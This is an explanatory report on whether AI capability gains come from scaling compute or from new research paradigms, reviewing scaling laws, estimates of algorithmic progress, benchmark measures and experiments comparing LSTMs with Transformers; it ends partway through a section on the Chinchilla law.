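# Do major AI gains come from new research paradigms or from scale? Judging the record and forecasting the next breakthrough

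## The dispute and the terms needed to judge it

Artificial intelligence has improved quickly since the early 2010s, and the people who build it and forecast it disagree about why. Some credit scale, because results improved as companies trained their systems with far more computing power and data. Others credit occasional inventions. One of their examples is the Transformer, the neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that most language models now use. Another is reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, and which appeared in 2024 and spread in 2025. If scale explains most of the progress, a forecast of AI is largely a forecast of chips, electricity and investment. If inventions explain most of it, forecasters have to guess when the next one will come, and a smooth past trend is a less reliable guide than it seems.

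### How developers make and use a language model

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers set most of the parameters' values in pretraining. They run a very large body of text through the network, compare its predictions with the actual next tokens, and after each batch adjust the parameters slightly to make those tokens more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the tokens the network is trained to predict.

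A freshly pretrained model continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training, which is all the training after pretraining, turns the model into something people can use. Developers fine-tune it on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each use of the model once it is in service is called inference. The network has to run again for every token it writes, so a long answer takes more computation than a short one.

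Compute is the number of arithmetic operations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train or run a model. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters that reads 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Running the same model takes roughly two FLOP per parameter per token, which is 2 × 10^14 FLOP for a thousand-token answer and twenty times as much if the model first writes 19,000 tokens of reasoning. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. Two thousand of these chips would need about 58 days.

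Developers track pretraining with a number called the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. For each token of that text they take the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, take the negative logarithm, and average:

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(token i, given the tokens before it)

A lower loss is better. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is easier to picture. A loss of 2.08 corresponds to a perplexity of 8, about the uncertainty of a choice among eight equally likely tokens. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes loss as a measure of how well a raw pretrained model compresses the information in text. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, adds that the loss does not depend on the RL stage, where models learn skills such as solving science problems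 and writing code. So a forecaster who tracks only the loss will miss any advance that comes from post-training.

### What a scaling law relates

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to a series of training runs, for how loss falls as developers add compute, data or parameters. For compute alone the usual form is a power law:

L(C) = E + A · C^(−a)

C is training compute. E is the loss that remains however much compute is used, because text is partly unpredictable. A sets the initial amount of removable loss, and the exponent a sets how fast that loss shrinks as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues published the best-known early version in 2020, and a DeepMind team revised that version's advice on model size in 2022 with the Chinchilla law.

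Suppose, with invented but plausible numbers, that E = 1.7, A = 0.4 and a = 0.15, and measure compute in multiples of a first training run. The loss is 2.10 for that first run (C = 1), 1.98 with ten times the compute, 1.90 with a hundred times and 1.84 with a thousand times. Each tenfold increase lowers the loss by less than the one before (0.12, then 0.08, then 0.06) and takes ten times as much additional compute. But the loss keeps falling toward its floor of 1.7, and a company can predict roughly how much its next investment will lower it.

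The formula does not include usefulness. Predicting what a model can do from its loss requires a separate relation, which may have a different shape. Kaplan does say that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but how a given fall in loss translates into solved problems has to be measured.

### Three accounts of where progress comes from

Advocates of scale usually cite *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay that Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, published in March 2019. The essay reviews seventy years of AI research and concludes that general methods that make use of computation eventually outperform the alternatives by a large margin. Sutton's explanation is economic. Computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, but a research project lasts only a few years, so researchers plan as though their computing power will stay the same and try to improve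 their systems by building in what they know about the problem. This helps at first, but progress later plateaus and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way, while a cruder method on a larger machine overtakes it.

His cases come from four fields. In chess, the system that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Massive search also succeeded in Go twenty years later, combined with learning from games the programs played against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed systems built on human knowledge of words and the vocal tract, beginning with a competition in the 1970s. In computer vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones.

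Sutton's claim in *The Bitter Lesson* is narrower than the version people often quote, in which ideas do not matter and size does. He names search and learning as the two classes of method that seem to scale without limit, but somebody still had to find each working version of them. Even his vision example keeps some built-in structure, since the networks use convolution, which runs the same small filter over every part of an image. A writer on Econlib, an economics site, reread the essay in early 2026 and concluded that scaling works but that its efficiency depends on human insight into how to structure these systems. A reader replied that a call for better learning algorithms is "in no way a refutation" of Sutton. The reader seems to be right, because *The Bitter Lesson* is about which kind of method wins over decades. It leaves open how much of any particular year's gain came from a new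 method and how much from a bigger machine, and it has no numbers for working that out.

Ilya Sutskever co-wrote the 2012 AlexNet paper on image recognition, which helped start the present wave of neural-network research. He was chief scientist of OpenAI until 2024 and then founded the company Safe Superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he described an age of research from about 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from about 2020 to 2025. He said the field was now back in an age of research, "just with big computers".

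His argument starts with pretraining, which gave companies a recipe for better results: mix compute and data into a network of a certain size, then scale everything up. Managers like this because it is a lower-risk way to spend money than telling researchers to go and discover something. But the supply of data is finite, and by 2025 the scale was already very large. He thought another hundredfold increase would make a difference but would not transform everything. The problem he sees is that models generalise dramatically worse than people do. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every technique, while another student practises for a hundred hours, does nearly as well, and goes on to have the better career.

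Sutskever distinguishes ideas that save compute from ideas that achieve what compute alone would not, and his forecast concerns the second kind. This distinction is useful for the whole dispute. Value functions illustrate the first kind. When developers train a model by RL in the simplest way, the model may take thousands of steps before anyone grades the result, and it learns nothing until then. A value function, a learned estimate of how well things are going partway through, would let it learn sooner. Sutskever expects value functions to be useful but doesn't count them as the missing piece, because anything they make possible is possible without them, "just more slowly".

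Headlines reported the interview as an announcement that scaling was over. According to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), Sutskever clarified on X within days that current scaling would keep delivering improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing. The Decoder described this as walking his comments back. It reads more like a repetition, since he had already told Patel that current methods would continue to improve, though he had also said they would go some distance and then "peter out". *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, had interpreted the interview in line with his clarification from the start, and distinguished treating artificial general intelligence as a matter of scaling from treating it as a matter of research.

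The clarification makes his position harder to test, because it fits both continued progress and a feeling that something is lacking. He would not tell Patel what his own ideas were. But the symptom he named can be tested by checking whether skill that a model gains in one kind of task carries over to others without a fresh round of training for each. Sutskever has not turned away from scale either. In July 2026 Nvidia invested in his company, and 余 (2026) reported in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* that the deal should raise the company's compute about tenfold. Sutskever said that the company had research worth scaling.

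Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, credits both scale and invention in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He writes that scaling laws hold, so spending more on training gives smoothly better results. In his illustrative figures, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same results with less compute. A twofold "compute multiplier", for example, produces the 40% model for $5 million instead of $10 million. Amodei writes that every leading company regularly finds such multipliers, often of about 1.2, sometimes of about 2 and occasionally of about 10.

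Companies occasionally change what they scale. From 2020 to 2023 it was mainly pretraining. In 2024 they began to scale RL that trains a model to write out a chain of thought, and they found large gains in mathematics, programming contests and similar tasks with checkable answers. Because nobody had yet spent much on this second stage, going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for a huge gain. Amodei expected companies to raise this spending quickly, into the hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. On this account, a new method matters chiefly because it gives companies another way to use compute, and progress is fastest just after they adopt it, while each tenfold increase in spending is still cheap.

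None of these authors is neutral. Amodei was arguing for export controls on chips, and that case is weaker if clever methods can replace hardware. Sutskever runs a company that has less compute than its rivals and is betting on research. Sutton had spent his career on general learning methods. Their views still deserve consideration, but these interests are a reason to look for independent evidence. Some of their claims are also hearsay. Sutskever said companies now use more compute on RL than on pretraining, but he attributed this to what people say on Twitter.

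### What people mean by a paradigm

Sutskever and Amodei agree on most of the facts about 2024 and 2025. Both say that the field had scaled pretraining and then began to scale RL as well. Amodei considers this a textbook paradigm shift. Sutskever calls it a transition from one type of scaling to another, places it inside the age of scaling, and is still waiting for the real change. Much of their apparent disagreement comes from the word "paradigm", which people in the field use in at least three senses.

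Sometimes "paradigm" means an architecture, the design of the network. The standard example is the move from the LSTM, a network that reads text one token after another, to the Transformer, which relates all the tokens of a passage to each other in parallel. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates the Transformer's advantage at 10 to 50 times at large scale. For multi-query attention, a later modification of the Transformer, it estimates a factor of about 1 in training, meaning no gain. By this definition, reasoning models are not a new paradigm, because they are Transformers.

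Sometimes "paradigm" means a training signal, the thing a model learns from. In pretraining the signal is the next token of existing text, and in RL it is a score on the model's own attempts. The Decoder's headline about a "learning paradigm" uses the word in this sense. Most of what Sutskever hopes for also fits this sense, since he wants a learner that picks up a skill from little experience, as a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours. By this standard the reasoning models were a real change, though perhaps a modest one, because developers had been using RL in post-training for some years.

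Sometimes, as in Amodei's essay, "paradigm" means a place to use compute. Reasoning models fit this definition in two ways, since developers can use more compute in the RL stage and users can use more for inference while the model reasons.

People can use "paradigm" in different senses without noticing. One person says there has been no new paradigm since 2017, meaning an architecture, and another answers that there was one in 2024, meaning a place to spend compute. Both are right, but this settles nothing about the next five years. "Innovation" is ambiguous too. Amodei thought the company's real innovation was DeepSeek-V3, a pretrained model with clever engineering for efficiency. He found R1, the reasoning model built on top of it, much less interesting as research, even though R1 was the one that belonged to the new paradigm.

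From here on, a paradigm change means a new architecture, training signal or place to use compute that changes how performance improves with further compute. It alters the shape of the scaling curve or adds a new one. An ordinary improvement only multiplies C in the scaling law. For example, a method that makes training three times as efficient gives, at every scale, the loss that the old method would have reached with three times the compute. Such a gain counts as optimisation, even if the factor is ten.

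Suppose, using the same invented numbers, that a new method leaves E and A unchanged but raises the exponent a from 0.15 to 0.20. At the scale of the first run, the two methods have the same loss. At a hundred times that compute, the new method's loss is 1.86 instead of 1.90, and the old method would need about 4.6 times as much compute to match it. At ten thousand times, the old method would need more than twenty times as much. The replacement of LSTMs by Transformers looks like such a case, since the difference between them grows with scale, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. RL for reasoning fits the definition in another way, because it adds a second quantity of compute that has no term in the pretraining formula.

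Under this definition, it may be impossible to tell a paradigm change from a neat trick in the year when it appears, because a change of slope shows only after somebody has scaled the method up. Sutskever observed to Patel that no experiment in the Transformer paper used more than 64 graphics processors from 2017, and concluded that good ideas need some compute but far from the largest amount. Patel replied that the Transformer became the standard only as people validated it at higher and higher levels of compute, and Sutskever agreed. Confirming that an idea is right can therefore take much more compute than developing it.

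### Observations that would separate the accounts

History does not easily show whether progress came from compute or ideas, because both grew together. Amodei gives one reason: when a method makes training cheaper, companies spend the same amount or more to train a smarter model. Researchers also need compute to run the experiments in which they find better methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build this second link into a model of the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR of the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. Both time horizon and compute grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. They derive that if investment in compute also feeds the search for algorithms, growth in time horizon is proportional to growth in compute, so a slowdown in compute would slow time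 horizon too. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumed link, which Sutskever doubts when he says that proving a new idea does not require the largest machines.

The accounts lead to different expectations where compute and methods do not change together: in comparisons at fixed compute, in the timing of jumps, and in any period when compute grows more slowly. The table lists these expectations. They are inferences from texts that were not written as forecasts of this kind, and Sutton's row is a particular stretch because it applies a claim about decades to a few years.

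| Account | Gains at fixed compute | Spacing of jumps | If compute growth slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton: general methods that use more computation win | Small or short-lived where they come from built-in human knowledge; the best general methods show their advantage as compute grows | Jumps come when cheaper computation makes a general method practical, sometimes decades after the first attempts | Progress slows with it; Whitfill and colleagues give a version with numbers |
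| Sutskever: ages of research and of scaling | Modest within the current recipe; large once someone finds the missing principle, and visible on moderate hardware | Years apart and irregular, with steady improvement in between | The current recipe yields less, but the search for the missing principle goes on almost as before |
| Amodei: new methods open new places to spend compute | A steady stream of multipliers, mostly near 1.2, sometimes 2, rarely 10 | A burst after each opening, fading as spending on the new stage catches up | Multipliers still arrive; a young curve cushions the slowdown for a while, a mature one does not |

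## Expressing an advance as an amount of compute

Researchers usually compare a new method with a bigger machine by measuring both in compute. They ask how much more compute the old method would have needed to match the new one, and call this the compute-equivalent gain. Amodei calls it a compute multiplier.

### From a loss curve to a gain

Take the invented scaling law from the previous section, L(C) = 1.7 + 0.4 · C^(−0.15). With ten times the compute of the first run, the old method reaches a loss of 1.98. Suppose researchers clean up the training data, use the same amount of compute and reach 1.95. They can solve the formula for the compute at which the old method would have got there:

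C = (0.4 / (1.95 − 1.7))^(1/0.15) ≈ 23

The old method would need 23 units of compute to match the new model, which used 10, so the gain is about 2.3. Effective compute is the gain multiplied by the actual compute, here 2.3 × 10 = 23 units, and it marks the new model's equivalent position on the old method's curve.

The conversion magnifies small errors in the loss because the curve is nearly flat. If the new loss were 1.94, the old method would need 30 units of compute and the gain would be 3.0. A half-percent difference in the loss changes the gain by about 30 percent.

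Researchers can measure a gain by training a model with and without the new method, as Epoch AI did for several algorithms on a scaled-down GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. More often they infer it from models others have published. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the Transformer was worth 7.2 times the compute of the older networks in their data, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. They also cite an earlier comparison on English–French translation, in which a Transformer needed 61 times less compute to match a 2014 design. They calculated that choosing model size by the Chinchilla law gave a compute gain of 1.75 times at the scale of GPT-2 and 4 times at the scale of PaLM, a much larger Google model.

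The size of a gain therefore depends on the task and the scale, and a single number can mislead when the gain grows with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports such growth for the Transformer.

### Tracking the least compute that reaches a level

Software progress is any reduction in the training compute needed for a given capability that comes from better algorithms or data. The simplest way to estimate its yearly rate is to pick a capability level, then list the first model that reached it and every later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The rate is the slope when these models' training compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale against date.

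Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this method to ten overlapping bands of capability. The yearly reduction in compute ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. The method doesn't require a theory of how capability depends on compute, but each line is fitted to only a handful of models, so the estimate can be badly wrong if the first model was inefficient. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, in a year, but xAI had probably used a great deal of compute for the level of capability it reached.

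The result also depends on the level of performance chosen as the target. Early models can reach an easy target with modest extra compute, so algorithms seem unimportant, but they might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard one, which makes algorithms seem responsible for nearly all the progress. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* puts the resulting spread at around a factor of ten.

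Aaron Scher applied the same method in 2025 to models from 2023 to 2025, scoring them on an average of ten benchmarks. The compute needed to reach a given capability level fell 16-fold per year at the median across levels, and nearly 60-fold in a weighted average. Scher calls this catch-up progress because it measures how much less compute developers need to reach a level that somebody has already reached. These developers know the level is possible and can train on the first model's outputs. For forecasting the frontier, it would be more useful to know how much further the leading developer could get with the same compute, but this is harder to observe because it requires knowing what old methods would have achieved at today's scale.

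### Fitting a formula to compute and date

The alternative is to write down a formula for how capability depends on compute and date, and fit it to many models at once. Ho and colleagues (2024) did this for 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, using their loss on Wikipedia articles and on an older collection of text called the Penn Treebank. They started from the Chinchilla law, in which loss depends on the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

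L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

They then replaced N and D with effective amounts that grow exponentially with the publication date t:

N_eff = N · e^(g_N · t) and D_eff = D · e^(g_D · t)

Training compute is proportional to the number of parameters N times the number of training tokens D, so if better software makes effective N and D grow at rates g_N and g_D, effective compute grows at the rate g_N + g_D. "Algorithmic progress in language models" compares around 90 versions of a statistical model for estimating this growth. In the preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Better software therefore multiplies effective compute by 2^(12/8.4), or about 2.7, per year, which people usually round to 3.

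If that rate held from 2014 to 2023, better algorithms were worth about a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Actual training compute grew about a million-fold, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. Because these factors multiply, it makes sense to compare them on a log scale, where compute accounts for 58% of the growth and algorithms for 42%.

The paper also divides the improvement between scale and algorithms using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. It attributes 60 to 95% of the improvement to larger models and datasets and 5 to 40% to algorithms. The algorithmic share falls over time, from about 41% between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 LSTM to 7% between a 2018 Transformer and GPT-3. Ho and colleagues found no slowdown in algorithmic progress after the Transformer, so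 they think the share fell because companies began to spend much more on compute.

This is good evidence for the scale account, but only for pretraining up to 2023. The paper cannot separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training data. The 22,000-fold saving is also an extrapolation, and no pair of models in the dataset shows a saving close to that size.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* replaces the loss with a capability score derived from many benchmarks, and uses a simpler formula:

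capability = k · ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the software. To estimate k, the paper uses families of models that Meta trained in different sizes with the same recipe. Three generations of Llama models give an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 per year, so the compute needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. Using k from Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4, and using k from Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. A lower k gives a larger factor because more of the observed progress then has to come from software. It isn't clear why Llama 3.1 is so different.

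The same figures imply another estimate of how much progress came from software rather than compute. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units per year, and would have risen by about 0.3 with compute held fixed. Software would then account for roughly half of the gain, a larger share than in the 2024 results. But the fixed-compute estimate ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units, so software's share could be anywhere from a fifth to nearly all.

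Whitfill and colleagues instead use METR's time horizon. In the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, doubling the training compute lengthens the time horizon by about 37%. Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold per year. Matching that growth through scale alone would have required compute to grow about 14-fold each year. If compute actually grew about fourfold, software accounts for the remaining factor of roughly 3.4. Their own calculation, which uses more careful inputs, gives a factor of 3.5, with an interval from about 2 to 37.

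### The estimates side by side

Epoch AI collected these results in a newsletter by Anson Ho in February 2026, and added a best guess that also covers post-training.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Interval or range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3x | 1.5x to 64x (95%, recalculated later with updated data) | Formula fitted to loss; pretraining only |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3x (3.5x before rounding) | 2x to 40x (95%) | Formula fitted to time horizon |
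| Ho and colleagues (2025), main method | 6x | 1x to 50x across model families | Capability score, slope from Llama families |
| Same data, direct observation | 10x (median) | 2x to 400x across capability bands | Least compute to reach a level |
| Same data, ordinary regression | 20x | 7x to 40x (95%) | Capability score on compute and date |
| Scher (2025) | 16x (median) to about 60x (weighted average) | 2x to 200x (80%), around an overall guess of 20x | Least compute to reach a level |
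| Epoch AI (2026), best guess | 10x | 2x to 50x (80%) | Judgement, including post-training |

Some of the disagreement is about what to count. The 2024 paper leaves out gains from post-training. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models alone brought a roughly tenfold post-training gain on some benchmarks. Scher measures catch-up, which is probably faster than progress at the frontier.

Much of the rest comes from analysts' choices about how to use the same data. Ho and colleagues (2025) get 6x if they follow the models that led in capability and 9x if they follow those with the most efficient software. They get about 3x if they estimate k from all models together instead of from the Llama families. Later models have more compute and better software, so this estimate attributes some of the gains from software to compute.

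The estimates are also less independent than they look in the table. Anson Ho is the lead author of the 2024 and 2025 papers and made the 2026 best guess, which he says might change from day to day.

Software's share of the growth in effective compute depends on which estimate of software progress is used. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of frontier models grew four- to fivefold per year. If we take 4.5 and compare logarithms as before, software's share is 42% at a 3-fold improvement per year and 60% at 10-fold. Over Epoch AI's range, from 2-fold to 50-fold, the share runs from about 32% to 72%. A forecaster who accepts the best guess should therefore give software somewhat more credit than compute, but with little confidence.

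### Where the estimates can go wrong

Each method needs a date, a capability score and a training compute figure for every model, but companies often keep the compute figure secret. So little data on post-training compute is public that Epoch AI sees no reliable way to estimate a trend, even though leading companies now put much of their effort into post-training.

A subtler problem is that the 2024 formula assigns the same software quality to every model published on the same date, even though Anthropic, xAI and a university group have software of different quality. The assumption would do little harm if these differences were unrelated to how much data and compute each developer used. But *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) points out that developers choose how far to scale after seeing how well their methods work in smaller experiments.

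The fit underestimates software progress if the developers with the best methods also use the most data, because it attributes some of the methods' effect to the data. If good methods instead let a developer beat its rivals with less data, the estimate is too high. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% per year is estimated as 16.5% in a case of the first kind and 93% in a case of the second. The size of these errors depends on how much developers differ, which he had to assume.

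Experiments that hold the software fixed suggest that the estimated rate of software progress is too high. They put the exponent β, which measures how fast loss falls with more data, at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues (2024) get 0.04. The formula for the rate has β in the denominator, so if the experiments are right, the 2024 rate could be about nine times too high. Correcting for that would reduce threefold growth per year to about 13% per year. Whitfill offers this only as a first pass, and the 2024 paper gives another explanation, that most of its models are of a size where steep and shallow scaling laws are hard to tell apart. Still, Anson Ho called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper. The 2025 estimates that take their slopes from model families with fixed software avoid part of the problem, but they depend on only two or three families.

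Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, creates another problem for this measure. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's language model BERT and took about 3% of the compute. The usual method counts only the smaller model's training, so it gives a gain of more than thirtyfold. But this leaves out the compute used to train BERT, and distillation by itself doesn't produce a model better than the original. Ho and colleagues (2025) therefore excluded models they believed to be distilled. Including those models changed their main estimate only from 6x to 5x, which is mildly reassuring. But companies often don't disclose which of their models are distilled, so some probably remained in both versions.

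Developers can also train for the benchmarks. The 2025 paper tested for this by comparing benchmarks on which a leading company had published a score with benchmarks on which none had. Models did better on the first set by 0.12 units, which is less than three months of progress at the usual pace, and the difference was not statistically significant. This result rules out little, because a company that trains heavily on mathematics and programming problems will improve on both sets, whether or not its models improve at much else.

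Anson Ho still thinks that software improves several times over each year, because different approaches agree. But the approaches share data and flaws, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A simpler comparison may be more persuasive. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, yet it does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. From this, Epoch AI calculates that software improved 2x to 5x per year. The comparison covers only one pair of models and one test, but it is hard to reconcile with a rate as low as 13% per year.

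### What the yardsticks measure

All these estimates depend on how the analyst defines equal capability. Loss is the oldest and smoothest measure, and it lets researchers compare models from 2012 with models from 2023. But it doesn't capture post-training, and it is sensitive to details such as how much preceding text the model can see. Ho and colleagues (2024) calculate that the yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts may have been 10 to 60% as large as the reduction from better algorithms.

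A single benchmark measures something closer to what people want from a model, but it distinguishes between models only over a narrow range of ability. GPT-2 and the original GPT would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much better. On an easy benchmark, strong models all get close to full marks.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many benchmarks into one scale, using the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model m gets a capability C_m, and each benchmark b gets a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The predicted score is

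score = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above that difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above should score 88%. A computer adjusts the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predictions fit the real scores as closely as possible. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models' scores link those tests.

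The index's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. GPT-5 scored 2.65 in the paper, while GPT-6 Astra led the published index in September 2026 with 166. A single score also leaves out differences between kinds of task. On Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, Claude Fable 5.1 trailed GPT-6 Astra overall, 164 to 166, but led it on software engineering, 167 to 164. A different mix of benchmarks could change which model ranks first.

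METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It timed skilled people on a range of software tasks and ran the models on the same tasks. It then fit an S-shaped curve like the ECI's to each model's results, using the logarithm of the human time as the measure of difficulty. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. This is easier to picture than an index score, but it mostly covers software work, and succeeding half the time is not enough for many jobs. Newer models also use more compute when they run, which a comparison of training compute leaves out.

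The ECI and the time horizon rank models fairly similarly. Ho and colleagues (2025) found that their capability score explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Each additional unit of capability corresponds to about a 40-fold longer horizon, so a steady rise in the score corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon.

Gregory Lewis argues that there is no fact about which picture is right, because none of these measures is an interval scale, on which equal steps mean equal amounts of improvement. The spacing of ECI scores depends on the S-shaped curve that its designers assumed, and another curve could space the models differently. The time horizon is measured in minutes, but equal differences in minutes may not be equal differences in ability. If they were, the update from Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 293 minutes, to Opus 4.6, with 719, would have added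 more capability than the whole history of AI before it. Loss has the same problem, since nobody knows how much ability a fall of 0.1 represents.

Lewis's argument weakens some uses of these numbers more than others. Claims that progress has sped up, or that software supplied half of the yearly rise in capability, require a scale on which equal intervals represent equal differences in capability. So does the formula that makes capability a straight line in the logarithm of compute. A compute-equivalent gain only requires judging that two models are equally good, which stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change. For estimating these gains, tracking the least compute that reaches a level therefore has an advantage over the fitted formulas, even though its results are noisier.

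## Testing whether efficiency came from a few large changes or many small ones

The 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for the decade to 2023 is a residual, the part of the improvement in published models that compute doesn't explain. It doesn't identify any particular algorithm, and could have come from hundreds of small improvements or from one or two large ones. A forecaster needs to know which, because a steady supply of small improvements will probably continue next year, but nobody can predict when the next large one will come.

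Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT FutureTech trained small models with old and new methods to identify the algorithms behind the efficiency gains. The revised version of their paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attributes 88% of the gain they could reconstruct to two changes. At large scale, the benefit of both changes grows with the amount of compute a developer has.

### Replacing one component at a time

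The group began with ablations, in which researchers replace one component of a model, retrain it and see how much worse it gets. Their baseline was a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, about 1/400 the size of GPT-2. They measured how much compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every variant could reach.

No single change doubled efficiency. Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network in a manageable range, and moving it from after each layer to before it gave a 1.87x gain. Switching from stochastic gradient descent to AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting the network's parameters, gave 1.67x. A newer way of encoding each token's position gave 1.44x, and a newer activation function gave 1.17x. Switching between common learning-rate schedules changed efficiency by less than 5%.

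The gains also overlap. If the separate gains from four changes that became standard after 2017 multiplied, the total would be 3.55x, but the measured gain from all four was 1.33x. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T. Swapping one part at a time therefore exaggerates each part's contribution, and any forecast that multiplies published compute multipliers will overstate the total gain.

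Switching from an LSTM to a modern Transformer improved efficiency 7.9x at this loss. The group then multiplied this by outside estimates for three things they hadn't tested: about 3x for better datasets, 1.6x for better tokenizers and 2x for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network runs for each token. The total is about 76x, and Ho and colleagues' figure is 290 times larger.

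### Two networks with different slopes

An LSTM (long short-term memory) reads a passage one token at a time and carries forward a list of numbers as its memory of what it has read. At each token, learned gates control how much of the memory to erase, how much new information to store and how much to use for the next prediction. Everything the network will use later has to fit into this fixed-size memory.

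A Transformer keeps a separate representation of every token, and its attention step compares each token with all the earlier ones, gives each earlier token a weight, and adds up their contributions by weight. When it reaches the word "she", it can give a high weight to a name forty tokens back, whereas an LSTM relies on a memory it has updated forty times since reading the name. A Transformer can also process all the tokens of a training passage at once, which suits modern chips. This makes training faster but doesn't reduce the number of operations, so it can't by itself explain a gain measured in FLOP.

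To see how the two types of network scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text. They tuned the learning rate separately for each type. They also improved the LSTMs by using one layer, since two did worse, and by leaving out dropout, a traditional safeguard against overfitting that raised the loss here. They fitted the usual power law, L(C) = E + A · C^(−a), to the best results at each level of compute, with E set at 1.9.

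The exponent a was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's removable loss shrinks faster as compute grows. At a removable loss of 3.4, equivalent to the total loss of 5.3 used in the ablations, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. At a removable loss of 2.5, it needed 29 times as much. Extending the curves to the compute levels of 2017, when the Transformer was introduced, gives a factor of about 77.

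Setting the two power laws equal and solving for the LSTM's compute shows that the Transformer's advantage is proportional to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, where C is the Transformer's compute. Each tenfold increase in C makes the advantage about 2.4 times larger.

The researchers also trained a "retro" Transformer without the four later changes. Its exponent was 0.089, close to the modern one. Replacing the optimiser hardly changed the slope either. The post-2017 improvements they tested mostly shift the curve, while the Transformer itself changed its slope. Only the Transformer therefore meets this report's definition of a paradigm change.

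### Why Chinchilla's balance beat Kaplan's

The second large change corrected how developers divide their compute. A company with a fixed budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. Based on their 2020 scaling law, Kaplan and his colleagues recommended using a tenfold increase in compute for about 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as many tokens. The Chinchilla paper of 2022 found that the two should grow at roughly the same rate. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error to using small test models, leaving some parameters out of the count, and giving every model the same length of warm-up, the period when the learning rate gradually rises.

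Gundlach and colleagues calculate the cost of the error from the Chinchilla law with its fitted constants:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

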